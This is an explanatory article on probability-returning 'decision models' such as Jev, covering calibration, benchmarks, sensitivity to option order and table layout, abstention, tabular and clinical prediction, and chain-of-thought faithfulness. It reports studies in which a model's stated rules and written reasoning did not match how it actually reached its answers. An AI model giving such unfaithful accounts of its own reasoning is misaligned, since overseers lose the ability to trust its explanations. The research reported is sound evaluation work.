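The bank's software needs only a probability of default to apply its cut-off. Decision models return a probability for each permitted answer and no text. TypeSafe AI, a San Francisco company, announced Jev, the first such model, in mid-September 2026. The company's founder, Diogo Almeida, had worked at OpenAI on the methods behind ChatGPT.

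Competitors followed within weeks. The internet company Cloudflare released Clef and the developer Jared Palmer released Kev, both with *open weights*, meaning anyone can download the parameters. On 6 October, OpenAI opened a public test of its Decisions API, which is built on its language model GPT-6 Luna. A week later, *Microsoft Takes Aim at Jev With a Fast, Cheap Decision Model* (Smith, 2026) reported the release of Microsoft-Decision-1. OpenAI made its API generally available on 22 October, announcing the release in *Build more responsive apps with the Decisions API* (2026).

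### What goes in and what comes out

A request to Jev consists of a *state*, which is a text or a structured record, and one or more questions about it. TypeSafe AI's *Introduction* to the model describes three types of question:

- A *Choice* offers a list of options, and Jev returns a probability for each.
- A *Score* places the state on a scale of described levels. Jev returns a probability for each level and the average level weighted by those probabilities.
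- A *Noul* (short for Bernoulli, after the probability distribution for yes-or-no events) is a statement, and Jev returns the probability that it is true.

OpenAI's service has the same three types under slightly different names and also accepts images. According to Willison's *llm-openai-decisions 0.1a0* (2026), OpenAI charges 10 cents per million input tokens, TypeSafe charges 4.2 cents, and neither charges for output.

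For the loan, the state would hold the applicant's income, debt ratio, number of missed payments and the note about the bank's error. The question could be a Noul, "This applicant will default". If Jev returned 0.21, the bank's software would decline the loan because 0.21 is above the cut-off of 0.167.

Choice and Score answers also come with a "confidence" figure. Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev*, give the formula from Jev's documentation as (K × p − 1)/(K − 1), where K is the number of options and p the highest probability. With two options and a top probability of 0.9, the confidence is 0.8. Readers can easily mistake this figure for the probability that the answer is right.

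Jev can put a high probability on a wrong answer. Almeida writes that it "can't hallucinate", which is true in the narrow sense that it cannot invent a citation or return an answer outside the list.

Jev answers each question separately, so adding questions hardly slows it down, but the answers can contradict each other. A bank that asked separately whether an applicant would default and whether the applicant would repay could get probabilities of 0.25 and 0.85, even though the two should add up to 1. TypeSafe recommends questions that a knowledgeable person could judge in a few seconds, and advises developers to split up harder ones and combine the answers in code. The bank could ask only whether, according to the note, the bank was to blame for the missed payment. If the answer is a clear yes, the bank's software could set the count to zero and apply the ordinary risk formula.

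TypeSafe calls its training method Reinforcement Learning for Calibrated Decisions but has not published the full details of the method or Jev's size, architecture or training data. *Typed Decision Models on Tabular Data* (Zhang, Ye and Zha, 2026) notes that OpenAI does not document how its service computes probabilities. Outsiders can therefore study either product only by sending it requests. The open-weight versions show how to build such a model, but TypeSafe and OpenAI may have used different methods.

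### Three ways to build a decision model

The simplest method needs no further training. A developer can ask a language model a question, tell it to reply with a single letter, and read the next-token probabilities of the permitted letters instead of letting the model write one. Suppose the model gives "A" (default) 0.27, "B" (repay) 0.63 and all other tokens together 0.10. Dividing each letter's probability by their sum, 0.90, gives 0.30 for default and 0.70 for repayment.

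Deußer and colleagues read the probabilities of answer letters from two open-weight models, Qwen3.8-27B and the smaller Gemma-4-E4B. The median probability that went to other tokens was 0.3% for Qwen and less for Gemma. But a letter's probability is a prediction about text, and the method does not ensure that it matches how often the answer is right. On multiple-choice questions, Gemma's top answer had an average probability of 94% but was right only 73% of the time.

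A second method trains the model further, with a penalty that is lowest on average when the model reports the true frequency. Statisticians call such a penalty a *proper scoring rule*. The Brier score is one, and a short calculation shows why. Suppose an event happens with frequency q and the model reports r. On the 0-to-2 scale, the score is 2(1 − r)² if the event happens and 2r² if it does not, so the expected score is

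q × 2(1 − r)² + (1 − q) × 2r²
= 2(r² − 2qr + q)
= 2(r − q)² + 2q(1 − q).

The last term does not depend on the report. The term before it is zero when r = q and positive otherwise, so the model does best by reporting q.

Other reasonable-looking penalties lack this property. If the penalty were the distance between the report and the outcome, the expected penalty would be q(1 − r) + (1 − q)r. For q = 0.27, this is 0.27 + 0.46r, which is lowest at r = 0. A model trained with this penalty would report zero risk for these loans, and the bank would approve them and lose an average of 620 on each.

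The developer fixes the question and the options in advance, so a decision model cannot avoid a Brier penalty by choosing an answer that is sure to be wrong.

The training data contain individual outcomes but not q. If the model cannot distinguish between 100 loan files and 27 of those borrowers default, its average penalty is lowest when it outputs 0.27 for all of them. A model that does not use the notes can therefore be calibrated over the whole group even if it gives the same probability to a borrower who missed a payment and one whose payment the bank wrongly recorded as missed.

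The developers of Clef and Kev-27B started from Qwen3.8-27B and trained it with proper scoring rules. Both models did better than Qwen on all three tasks in Zhang and colleagues' study. When checking claims against a table, for example, Kev-27B was right 88.8% of the time, Clef 85.0% and Qwen 82.5%. However, Qwen wrote out its answers, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of training.

The third method is *distillation*, in which one model learns to imitate another. AI Engineer's *Jev CEO* (2026) notes that Almeida has written about several forms of it, including one in which the learner copies only final answers without seeing the reasoning behind them. A developer could run a reasoning model many times on each case and train a decision model to predict its answers in a single pass. Ruoss and colleagues did much the same in chess by training a network on the results of Stockfish's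 search.

In the earlier example, 59% of a reasoning model's runs on the loan file ended in approval, so a model that imitated it perfectly would return 0.59 for "approve". By the derivation above, a proper scoring rule rewards that report, because q here is how often the reasoning model approves the loan, not the applicant's chance of repaying. If the reasoning model makes the same mistake in most runs, the imitating model will make it with high confidence.

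### Jev on 37 datasets

Deußer and colleagues tested Jev on 37 public datasets, with one fixed wording for each and no worked examples. They sent 346,009 requests, which cost $9.15, and scored Qwen and Gemma on the same requests by reading their answer-token probabilities. Jev scored higher than Gemma on all 37 datasets. It scored higher than Qwen on 27 and lower on nine, though many of the differences from Qwen were small.

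| Dataset and task | Jev accuracy | Qwen accuracy | Jev calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB: is a film review positive? | 96.5% | 96.5% | 0.019 |
| WinoGrande: which of two words fits the gap? | 91.4% | 76.3% | 0.025 |
| CLINC150: which of 151 categories fits a request? | 89.5% | 88.8% | 0.025 |
| AfriXNLI: does one sentence follow from another, in 18 languages? | 64.0% | 63.6% | 0.165 |
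| Emotion: which of six emotions does a message express? | 58.5% | 57.1% | 0.279 |

Jev's calibration was good where its accuracy was high and poor where its accuracy was low, usually because it was overconfident. Unreliable labels, which were taken from hashtags, probably explain part of Jev's error on the Emotion dataset. Averaged over 33 datasets, Jev's calibration error was 0.074, almost the same as Qwen's 0.075, while Gemma's was 0.184. Reasonable calibration evidently does not always require special training. Jev's clearest advantage over Qwen was in accuracy.

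Jev's probabilities were less reliable for yes-or-no questions. When the researchers asked about many rare labels at once, such as 28 emotions, Jev gave "yes" an average probability of 0.21, but "yes" was correct only 4% of the time. Jev answers each question in isolation, so it cannot take into account that a message rarely expresses more than one or two emotions. A bank that received 0.21 for an applicant with a 4% risk would turn down a loan worth about 750 to it.

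Jev still ranked the labels well, so moving the threshold helped. On a set of contract terms, the researchers chose new thresholds using 1,000 separate examples, and the F1 score rose from 0.50 to 0.75. F1 combines the share of flags that are right with the share of true cases that are flagged. Husain and Saha (2026) report in *How To Use Decision Models for Evals* that they have seen developers keep the default threshold of 0.5 without checking it.

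Jev was weaker in languages with little written material. On a reading test in 122 language varieties, where guessing would score 25%, its accuracy was 97.2% in English but 37.4% in Nigerian Fulfulde. It also did badly when it had to read closely or draw several inferences, scoring 35% on a set of short mystery stories.

The researchers suspected that Jev's training data included questions from the exam benchmark MMLU, on which it had one of its best results. Jev scored 94.3% in subjects that need calculation and 91.3% in the rest, although TypeSafe lists arithmetic among Jev's weaknesses. Qwen and Gemma scored lower in the calculation subjects than in the rest, and so did Jev on a comparable Chinese exam.

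The researchers first moved every answer to a different letter. Jev's accuracy stayed at 94.3%, so it had not memorised the letters. They then removed the questions and showed Jev only the options. Accuracy fell to 31.5%, so Jev was not recognising the sets of options either. It could still have memorised questions together with their answers. Changing the numbers in the problems would test that, but they left this for later work.

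Jev also chose every move in several games. It picked the best action in 90% of blackjack decisions. It completed only 35% of a set of simulated household tasks, compared with 54.5% for Qwen, and often repeated actions that had done nothing. In a game on slippery ice, a player sometimes has to step away from the goal to avoid sliding into a hole. Jev almost never did so, and Qwen had the same problem.

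### Decisions that change with the wording or layout

The order in which a bank lists an applicant's income and debts does not affect the applicant's credit risk. Zhang and colleagues tested whether such details affect the outputs of four decision models (Jev, Clef, Kev-27B and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna Decisions) and three language models that write their answers. They sent each request in its original form and again in up to 21 kinds of rewrite that kept the content, such as renaming the options, shuffling the columns or turning a row of numbers into sentences.

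All seven models were sensitive to how the table was laid out. When the task was to classify a row, between 32% and 43% of each model's decisions changed under at least one rewrite of the table. Overall scores changed much less, because about as many decisions went from wrong to right as from right to wrong. A bank that checked only average accuracy could easily miss that the layout had determined the outcome for many applicants.

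The wording of the question mattered less for three of the decision models, Jev, Clef and Kev-27B. Renaming or reordering the options changed only 2% to 8% of their row classifications, although order cannot affect Clef because its software sorts the options first. Reversing the options changed 23% of the classifications by GPT-6 Luna Decisions, and at least 92% of those changes were to the option that now came first. The model gave the same decision every time it received an identical request, so a bank that tested it by repeating requests would not have detected this problem.

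A model's low confidence in a classification was a useful warning that rewriting the table could change it. Among the quarter of row classifications in which each decision model was most confident, rewrites changed only 1% to 3%. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to rewrites shifting the log-odds slightly, which matters only for borderline cases. They counted a change whenever a different option became the most probable, so with two options their threshold was 0.5, whereas the bank's is 0.167. If a new layout raises the log-odds by 0.3, a default probability of 0.14 becomes 0.18 and an approval becomes a refusal, while a probability of 0.03 becomes 0.04 and the loan is still approved.

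Some mistakes persisted through every rewrite, and the models were nearly as confident in them as in their stable correct decisions. These mistakes made up 17% to 23% of decisions in row classification and in a second task, spotting unusual records.

For a bank with thousands of past loans, the study gives a more basic reason not to use any of these models as a risk score. LightGBM, a boosted-tree program trained on all the available rows, scored 80.0 out of 100 for row classification on a version of F1 that weights every class equally. The best language model, GPT-6 Luna, scored 62.5, GPT-6 Luna Decisions 61.2 and Jev 52.1. The language models had seen far fewer labelled rows, but this is a limit of the method, because a request can hold only so many. With about 64 labelled rows or more, conventional methods matched or beat every language model given the same rows. Decision models make more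 sense where the bank has few past cases or where the evidence is text, such as the note.

Song, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models*, found Jev much more sensitive to the order of options. They tested two versions of Jev, 12 imitations and six language models on 1,700 difficult exam questions, each with the options in eight different orders. Jev was right about half the time, and its accuracy varied by less than two percentage points from one order to another. But of the 860 questions the newer version got right in the original order, it got 239 (28%) wrong in at least one of the other seven.

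Reversing the order of the options once changed 409 of that version's answers. Of these, 113 went from right to wrong, 120 from wrong to right, and 176 from one wrong answer to another. The choice of questions probably accounts for much of the difference from Zhang and colleagues' results. These questions were hard enough that Jev had low confidence in many of its answers, and some had as many as 32 options.

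Song and colleagues also sent every question eight times without changing the order. The imitations gave the same answer all eight times on 92% to 100% of questions, but lost between 23% and 64% of their initially correct answers after reordering. Four of the six language models kept more of their correct answers than Jev did. They could reason briefly before answering, so the comparison does not show whether the reasoning or some other difference between the models helped.

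### The black-box objection

Willison finds decision models uncomfortable because they give no reasons. A language model can explain its decision, though the explanation may be wrong. Jev returns only a number, so a user whose email it marks as spam cannot find out which words were responsible. Willison hopes nobody will use it to rank job applicants, since the number could hide bias. In a quick test, he asked it whether each city in the San Francisco Bay Area was a "Good city?" Cupertino, a wealthy suburb, ranked first and East Palo Alto, a historically poorer one, ranked last.

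Willison's partial answer is that users can experiment, because Jev is so cheap that thousands of test requests cost only cents. A user changes one part of the input, leaves the rest alone and sees how the probability moves. In an invented example, the bank sends Jev several versions of the loan file:

| Version of the file | Probability of default |
|---|---|
| Original, with the note about the bank's error | 0.21 |
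| Note removed | 0.24 |
| Note replaced by a sentence about opening hours | 0.23 |
| Note removed and missed payments set to zero | 0.13 |
| Original, with the fields in five other orders | 0.19 to 0.24 |

If Jev treated the note as true, the original file should get about the same probability as the one with no missed payments, which got 0.13. It gets 0.21, and the bank declines. The note seems to lower the probability by 0.03, but reordering the fields changes it by the same amount, so one file is not enough to tell whether the note has any effect.

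The bank could settle that by testing 200 files with similar notes, sending the first four versions of each in six different orders. At the average length of Deußer and colleagues' requests, these 4,800 requests would cost about 13 cents. If the note lowered the probability by 0.03 on average and removing the missed payment lowered it by 0.11, the bank would know that such notes have only about a quarter of the effect on Jev's probabilities that they should have if they are true.

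It would not know why. Jev might treat the notes as unreliable or fail to connect them with the count of missed payments, and either could produce the same numbers. Asking Jev whose error the missed payment was would not show which explanation is right. Jev answers each question in isolation, so it could answer that one correctly without having used the same information to estimate the risk.

A probe also tests only the details that someone thought to change. The bank could delete the applicant's address, find no effect and wrongly conclude that location does not affect Jev's output, when the name of a local employer had supplied the same information. Nor can the probe show whether 0.21 is the right probability. To check that, the bank would need to know how many similar borrowers defaulted.

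The results also apply only to the version tested. Deußer and colleagues tested Jev 1.13 in September, and Song and colleagues' study already includes version 1.14. If the bank switches to a new version, it has to run the probe again.

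## Which decisions improve when a model reasons first

A bank that is unsure about a decision model's number could pay more for a language model that writes out its reasoning first. Comparing the two products will not show what the reasoning contributes, because the reasoning model is usually also larger and trained differently. To separate the effects of reasoning, size and training, researchers have to change one and hold the other two fixed.

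### Accuracy and price across 87 tasks

Chen and colleagues compared 30 models on System1-Arena: 10 decision models, 7 commercial language models and 13 open-weight ones. The benchmark has 92,125 questions across 105 tasks, drawn from 268 public sources, including a corrected version of the German credit data. The commercial language models wrote their probabilities as numbers. For the open-weight ones, the researchers read the probabilities of the answer tokens. They switched reasoning off wherever they could and used the lowest reasoning setting for the five models that always reason.

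The main ranking covers 87 tasks, with 78,362 questions that each ask for a one-off judgement. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, one of the models that always reason, was the most accurate at 81.1%. Jev was right 72.6% of the time. Opus cost $10.38 per 1,000 requests and typically took 2.3 seconds, while Jev cost $0.05 and took 0.3 seconds. If each request contained one question, each additional right answer from Opus would cost about 12 cents. A bank would pay that to avoid a bad loan, but a company that filters a million messages a day would pay about $10,400 a day for Opus, compared with $52 for Jev.

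| Type of question | Claude Opus 5.5 (brief reasoning) | GPT-6 Sol (no reasoning) | Jev (decision model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | 61.6% | 53.3% | 44.1% |
| Structured data | 95.2% | 87.9% | 78.7% |
| Code | 82.0% | 74.2% | 65.9% |
| Knowledge and reasoning | 91.6% | 84.6% | 81.9% |
| Professional fields | 79.5% | 74.8% | 70.6% |
| Dialogue | 76.5% | 75.7% | 73.2% |
| Retrieval and ranking | 78.8% | 77.6% | 77.0% |
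| Safety and moderation | 86.2% | 90.7% | 86.7% |
| All 87 tasks | 81.1% | 77.4% | 72.6% |

Opus led Jev by 16 to 18 percentage points in forecasting, structured data and code, but by less than 2 in retrieval. It scored slightly lower than Jev on safety questions. The researchers counted refusals as wrong answers, which may have lowered Opus's score on questions that contain offensive or dangerous text.

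Reasoning cannot explain all of Opus's lead over Jev. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol ran without reasoning, and its lead over Jev was still more than half as large as Opus's. Sol also matched Grok 4.7, which wrote an average of 765 tokens per request and scored 77.5%. GPT-6 Astra, another model that always reasons, wrote only 55 tokens per request, compared with 37 for Sol, so written steps probably explain little of its 2.7-point lead over Sol.

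Among the open-weight Qwen3 models, all run without reasoning, accuracy rose with size, from 39.2% at 0.6 billion parameters to 59.3% at 8 billion and 65.0% at 32 billion.

Forecasting was the hardest area for most models. One task asks whether natural gas or one of two types of crude oil will rise most in price over 90 days. The best decision model here, OpenAI's, scored 48.3%, 13.3 points below Opus. GPT-6 Luna, the language model behind it, scored 49.2% without reasoning, so returning only probabilities lowered the score by about one point. Opus's forecasting score may be too high, because the outcomes were already known when the researchers ran the test, and a model with recent training data could have learned some of them.

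### The same model with and without written steps

Chen and colleagues also varied the amount of reasoning within each of four open-weight models. Each model wrote one chain of thought per question, up to 2,048 tokens long. The researchers cut this chain at several lengths and read the answer probabilities at each cut. The results for one of these models, Qwen3.8-27B, can be compared with those for Decision-2.0-Vega-27B, a decision model made by training Qwen3.8-27B further.

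| Version of Qwen3.8-27B | Accuracy | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 70.2% | 0.391 |
| Up to 2,048 tokens of reasoning | 75.6% | 0.430 |
| Further training as a decision model, no reasoning | 73.0% | 0.343 |

Reasoning raised accuracy more than the training did, but only the training improved the probabilities. With reasoning, Qwen's average confidence in its chosen answer rose from 81.4% to 97.4%, while its accuracy rose much less. This is probably because, as described earlier, the model becomes almost certain of the matching answer once its reasoning has reached a conclusion.

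The Brier score got worse even though accuracy improved, because it penalizes confident mistakes heavily. On a question with two options, raising confidence from 81.4% to 97.4% increases the score of a wrong answer by 0.57 and lowers the score of a right answer by only 0.07.

Such overconfidence could be expensive for the bank. If it approved applicants with a stated 97.4% chance of repaying and only 75.6% of them repaid, it would lose an average of 464 per loan.

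Opus gave the most accurate probabilities of all the models even though it reasoned first, with a Brier score of 0.232. It wrote its probabilities as numbers, whereas the researchers read Qwen's from the answer token. They did not try both methods on the same model, so it is unclear how much the difference in method contributed to Opus's better score.

Very short reasoning sometimes lowered accuracy. With a limit of 128 tokens, the accuracy of Google's DiffusionGemma fell from 69.7% to 56.3%. The interruption itself seems to be the cause, because accuracy also fell by 13.5 points when the researchers switched on DiffusionGemma's reasoning mode and ended the reasoning before the model had written any. Nobody had told the models about the limit, and when their reasoning was cut off, the most likely next text was often more reasoning rather than an answer. A model that had learned to reason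 briefly might do better.

In *S1Arena-MM*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026) extended the comparison to images, video and audio, with 51,060 questions and 33 open-weight models. Thirteen of the language models had a reasoning mode. Reasoning worsened the Brier scores of ten of them on images and twelve on video. The best decision model on images, d3, was right 69.7% of the time. Its developers had trained it from Qwen3.8-27B, which was right 64.8% of the time without reasoning. With about 400 tokens of reasoning per question, Qwen was slightly more accurate than d3, but its Brier score was still worse.

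Longer reasoning did not make up for a model's failure to extract evidence. On yes-or-no questions about physical events, such as whether two objects will touch, no model scored above 61%, and guessing would give 50%. No language model scored above 58% with reasoning.

In another task, the models had to detect whether and where someone had inserted a short clip into a long video. The decision model OneJev-27B was right 94.2% of the time when it read one frame per second, but its accuracy was only 60.2% to 84.6% when the researchers limited it to between 16 and 64 frames. For this kind of question, a company would do better to pay for more frames than for more reasoning.

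### Decisions that change the next situation

Unlike a single loan decision, shopping online or repairing software requires a series of decisions, each of which changes the situation the agent faces next. Researchers call this a *closed loop*. System1-Arena includes 138 simulated closed-loop environments, including web shopping, customer service, coding, robotics, games and driving. Chen and colleagues also tested the models on single steps from recorded episodes, where a mistake doesn't affect later steps.

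| Model | Single steps right | Episodes completed successfully |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 71.3% | 32.9% |
| Decision-2.0-Vega-27B | 67.8% | 26.5% |
| Jev | 67.8% | 17.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 67.8% | 5.7% |

Three models did equally well on single steps but very differently in the loops. The researchers suggest that errors may accumulate, as they can in a long chain of thought. A model that gets 67.8% of single steps right would get ten in a row right 2% of the time. Where mistakes can be undone, success also depends on how well a model recovers, which tests on recorded steps do not measure.

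Jev and Vega were probably more accurate than Qwen3.5-9B on the single-step questions they answered, even though the three models had similar scores. Jev gave no answer to about 13% of the questions and Vega to about 14%, and these counted as wrong, while Qwen3.5-9B answered them all. If the missing answers were spread evenly over the tasks, Jev and Vega were right on roughly 78% of the questions they answered. They almost always answered in the closed loops, so their higher accuracy could affect their results there.

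Further training as a decision model had mixed effects. Microsoft-Decision-1, which Microsoft trained from Qwen3.5-9B, succeeded in 12.4% of episodes, more than twice as many as Qwen. But OpenAI's decision service succeeded in 16.9%, while GPT-6 Luna itself succeeded in 22.9%.

Lin and colleagues give the clearest evidence that reasoning helps in closed loops. Their models played the BALROG games from screenshots and were scored on how far they got. Qwen3.8-27B scored 8.1% without reasoning and 28.0% with it, writing an average of 1,636 tokens per decision. Three decision models trained from Qwen3.8-27B scored between 22.0% and 33.3% without writing anything. Training can therefore help about as much as reasoning in these games, but the other nine decision models scored less than 4 points above or below the models they were built on.

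The games paused while the models decided, so slow reasoning carried no penalty. In a separate test on browser games that kept running, delays of up to 1.1 seconds per decision caused no measurable loss, but writing 1,636 tokens would normally take much longer.

In one test of spoken conversation, accuracy on recordings was a misleading guide to performance in live simulations. The models had to distinguish real interruptions from sounds such as "mm-hm", which only show that somebody is listening. On recordings, the decision model Clef-Omni was right 99.7% of the time, compared with 74.8% for the language model it came from. In live simulations where the user made only listening sounds, Clef-Omni wrongly stopped speaking in 77% of episodes, and the language model did so in 17%.

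### When none of the options is right

All the questions so far had a right answer among the options, but questions in practice sometimes don't. For example, a lawyer may ask which earlier ruling supports a claim when none of the rulings found supports it. In *Commit or Abstain?*, Demir (2026) tested whether models detect when no option is right.

Demir tested four decision models and six language models on CaseHOLD, a set of 5,314 excerpts from US court opinions. Each excerpt cites an earlier case, and the model must choose which of five statements describes what that case decided (its *holding*). Demir added a sixth option, that none of the five applies, and made it the correct answer in 1,670 items by replacing the right holding with a similar one from another case.

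| Model | Accuracy on the original test | Picked a holding when none was right | Chose "none" when a holding was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 78.3% | 30.1% | 26.2% |
| pplx-decider (decision model) | 88.1% | 56.5% | 1.8% |
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions | 72.2% | 60.8% | 9.5% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 77.6% | 67.1% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88.2% | 37.8% | 4.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 67.4% | 85.6% | 2.1% |

Jev made the fewest wrong picks, but it also rejected about a quarter of the right holdings. Accuracy on the original test did not reliably predict how often a model would pick a wrong holding when none was right. Perplexity's pplx-decider and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash were almost equally accurate on that test, but pplx-decider made this mistake much more often.

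A user can make a decision model more cautious by lowering the probability of "none" at which it abstains. When Demir set this threshold so that pplx-decider rejected as many correct holdings as Gemini, pplx-decider recognised 57.7% of the items with no correct holding. Gemini recognised 62.2% but cost 55 times as much.

The study does not cleanly isolate the effect of reasoning, because the language models ran at their lowest reasoning setting and GPT-4o-mini has no reasoning setting. The two versions of GPT-6 Luna come closest to a controlled comparison. The decision version made fewer wrong picks, but it rejected more correct holdings and was less accurate on the original test. More reasoning would not necessarily have helped, since training models to reason sometimes made them worse at abstaining in earlier work that Demir cites.

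Training alone greatly improved the small language model Qwen3-8B. Before training, it was right on 43.6% of the items in the version with "none", with a calibration error of 0.504. Demir trained it to reproduce Jev's probabilities on 10,000 other items, without showing it the right answers. Its accuracy rose to 63.8%, almost the same as Jev's, and its calibration error fell to 0.025. Training on the right answers instead raised accuracy to 74.9%. Demir read the answer from the next-token probabilities each time, so none of these gains came from written steps.

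Demir also combined the two kinds of model by accepting Gemini's answer only when pplx-decider agreed and sending the rest to a person. Wrong citations fell from 18.4% of items to 9.4%, but needless checks, where an item went to a person although the right holding was present, rose from 3.0% to 12.7%. Per 100 items, the combination prevents 9.0 wrong citations and adds 9.7 needless checks, so it is worthwhile if a wrong citation does at least 1.1 times as much harm as a needless check. That will usually be true, since courts have fined lawyers for wrong citations.

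### Learning from a table without tools

Finding a fact in a table is much easier than learning a pattern from its rows, so Claude Opus 5.5's 95.2% on structured data doesn't show that a bank could give a language model its past loans and ask which new applicants will default. In *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*, Garnelo and Czarnecki (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, on the harder task.

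Each request contained a table of cases with known outcomes, a set of new cases to classify, and an instruction to analyse the data before answering. The model could write up to 16,000 tokens but had no tools, so it could not run code to fit a classifier. The researchers compared the model with eight conventional methods, such as logistic regression and boosted trees.

The researchers first checked whether the language model had memorised any of the 19 datasets, many of which appear in textbooks. They removed every row of one class from the examples and asked the model to classify those rows. A method that learns only from the examples cannot give a label it has never seen, and all the conventional methods scored zero. The language model recovered the missing labels almost perfectly for two well-known datasets, on iris flowers and breast cancer, and to a large extent for two more. The researchers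 dropped these four datasets and another four on which no conventional method could beat guessing.

On the remaining 11, the language model did much worse than the conventional methods. Garnelo and Czarnecki tested five possible reasons.

| Suspected cause | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The classes overlap | Shift one class until it no longer overlaps with the other | A small gain, but still far behind the other methods |
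| The table arrives as a line of text for each row | Add the right answer as an extra column | The model nearly always finds the column and copies it |
| The numbers have too many digits | Round them to 1, 4 or 8 decimal places | No effect |
| The model has to make too many predictions at once | Ask for half or a quarter as many per request | No gain |
| The table has too many columns | Mix the columns into a varying number of new ones | Accuracy falls as the number of columns grows |

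In the last test, each new column was a sum of the original columns with random weights. In a loan table, for example, one new column might be 0.3 times the debt ratio plus 0.9 times the number of missed payments. A few such columns preserve much of the original information and more columns preserve more of it, so the conventional methods stayed level or improved as columns were added. Only the language model got worse. With about 16 or more columns, it did no better on most datasets than always guessing the most common class.

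Adding columns to the real data might have changed something besides their number, so the researchers repeated the test on artificial datasets with only two columns. They spread the same information over as many as 64 columns. The conventional methods again held steady or improved, but the language model's accuracy fell quickly.

The test may understate what a language model could do with a bank's records. The column headings were only numbers, so the model could not use what it had learned elsewhere about debt or missed payments. Losing such knowledge can make predictions much worse. *Evaluating Pretrained Language Semantics for Structured EHR Prediction Tasks* (2026) describes a language model trained further on hospital records. Its AUC for predicting deaths in intensive care fell from 0.887 to 0.772 when its developers replaced the descriptions of clinical events with bare codes.

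Garnelo and Czarnecki could describe how the model classified cases only when the tables had two columns. On those tables, it behaved much like a method that gives each case the label of similar cases, and the closest conventional method agreed with 91.6% of its predictions. On the wider tables, none of the 252 versions of conventional methods they compared it with agreed with more than 64.8%.

The model's explanation of its method did not help either. On 20 two-column tasks, the researchers asked the model for predictions, an explanation of the rule behind them, and that rule as a line of code, then drew the boundary the rule implied. The boundary did not match the data in 14 tasks. In ten of those, the predictions were also poor. In the other four, the predictions largely fitted the data, so the model had apparently not used its stated rule to make them.

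Both researchers have an interest in the result because they also wrote the white paper for Nexus, a model designed for tables. They tested only Claude Opus 4.6 on the wide tables and do not assume that later models will fail in the same way. Even if later models do better, cost would remain an obstacle. The researchers estimate that a table with 100,000 rows and 20 columns would take 16 million tokens, or about $80 per attempt at Opus 4.6's price.

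A model that can run code doesn't have to learn from the rows in text, but it still has to identify when it should fit a predictor. *TOPBENCH* (Ji, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 779 everyday questions about 35 tables. One asks what a 51-year-old man with a given body mass index should expect to pay for medical care. The answer is not in the table, so the model has to estimate it from data on similar people.

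Reasoning helped Qwen3 only when the model could run code. Without code, the reasoning version scored 0.44 on single predictions, against 0.57 for the non-reasoning version. In over half of all cases, the reasoning version repeated itself until it ran out of space. With code, the reasoning version scored 0.57 and the non-reasoning version scored 0.43, often searching the table for an answer instead of predicting one. Reasoning made much less difference to DeepSeek-V3.2, which scored 0.57 with reasoning and 0.59 without it when it could not run code, and 0.61 with reasoning and 0.58 without it when it could.

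The best language model with code, Gemini 3 Flash, reached 0.66, while a set of conventional predictors and TabPFN scored 0.76. The researchers had chosen the target and input facts for these predictors, whereas the language models had to work out both from the question. The comparison therefore shows how much a better choice of predictor could add, but it doesn't test how well the conventional methods would handle the whole task.

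### Predicting what happens to patients

Hospital records contain both tables and free text, like the loan file with its note. *ClinicRealm* (Zhu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 generative language models with conventional predictors on such records. The table below gives some of the results for predicting death in hospital. The language models in the table had no training on the hospital's past outcomes.

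| Predictor | Information used | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| AdaCare (specialised network), all training records | Structured records | 0.943 |
| GPT-4o, best prompt | Structured records | 0.860 |
| GPT-5 | Structured records | 0.813 |
| AdaCare, ten training examples | Structured records | 0.800 |
| GPT-5 | Structured records and notes | 0.920 |
| GPT-5 | Notes only | 0.976 |

The trained predictor was clearly best on structured records when it had plenty of past cases, but both language models beat it when there were only ten. GPT-4o, which does not reason before answering, did better than GPT-5, which does. But GPT-4o's AUC had been only 0.762 with a simpler prompt, so the prompt's wording mattered more than the difference between these two models.

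The very high figure for notes came from discharge summaries, which doctors write at the end of a stay, so the model was largely classifying stays that had already ended. A fairer test used notes from the first 24 hours after admission. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.908, compared with 0.880 for GatorTron, a smaller language model that the researchers had trained for the task. Adding the structured records to the discharge summaries made GPT-5's predictions worse.

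Other studies make it easier to separate the effects of reasoning from those of training. *EHR-R1* (2025) tested models on a range of decisions from patient records. The best general model without reasoning, Qwen2.5-72B, scored 0.354, while the best reasoning model, Qwen3-235B, scored 0.342 despite having over three times as many parameters. Shin and Kim (2026), in *GLoC-EHR*, trained a model on patient records and had it predict outcomes both directly and after citing evidence from the record. It ranked patients slightly better when it answered directly.

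Training can also correct the overconfidence that often comes with reasoning. *TRIAGE* (2026) describes a model trained to write a rationale before estimating a patient's risk. After training on example rationales, the model ranked patients about as well as the best specialised predictors, but its calibration error was 0.180. Reinforcement learning then reduced the error to 0.038 and improved the ranking slightly. The model wrote rationales at both stages, so the improvement came from the reinforcement learning.

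Zhu and colleagues also asked five clinicians to rate the written reasoning of the best language model for each task, on a scale from 1 to 5. For predicting whether patients would return to hospital within 30 days, the reasoning from structured records scored 3.60 for accuracy and safety, and the reasoning from notes scored 2.80. But the predictions from notes were better. GPT-5, for example, had an AUC of 0.86 with notes and 0.66 with structured records. A clinician who judged the predictions by the quality of the reasoning would therefore have trusted the worse ones more.

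## Whether the written steps show how the answer was reached

The clinicians who rated the models' reasoning about patients could judge whether it was medically accurate, but they could not tell from reading it whether it had produced the prediction. A bank has the same problem. Suppose a reasoning model writes that a debt ratio of 0.45 is too high for an income of 30,000 and refuses the loan. An employee then changes only the applicant's postcode and runs the model again, and it approves the loan. A loan officer would accept the reason given for the refusal, but the postcode, which that reasoning never mentioned, seems to have decided the case.

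### What a faithful chain has to do

A faithful explanation reports what actually produced the answer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, break this down into four requirements for a chain of thought:

- *Causal relevance*: each step matters to the answer. If the model would give the same answer after someone replaced a step with its opposite, the step was irrelevant.
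- *Causal dependence*: the answer depends on the steps, and not on something else that the steps merely justify.
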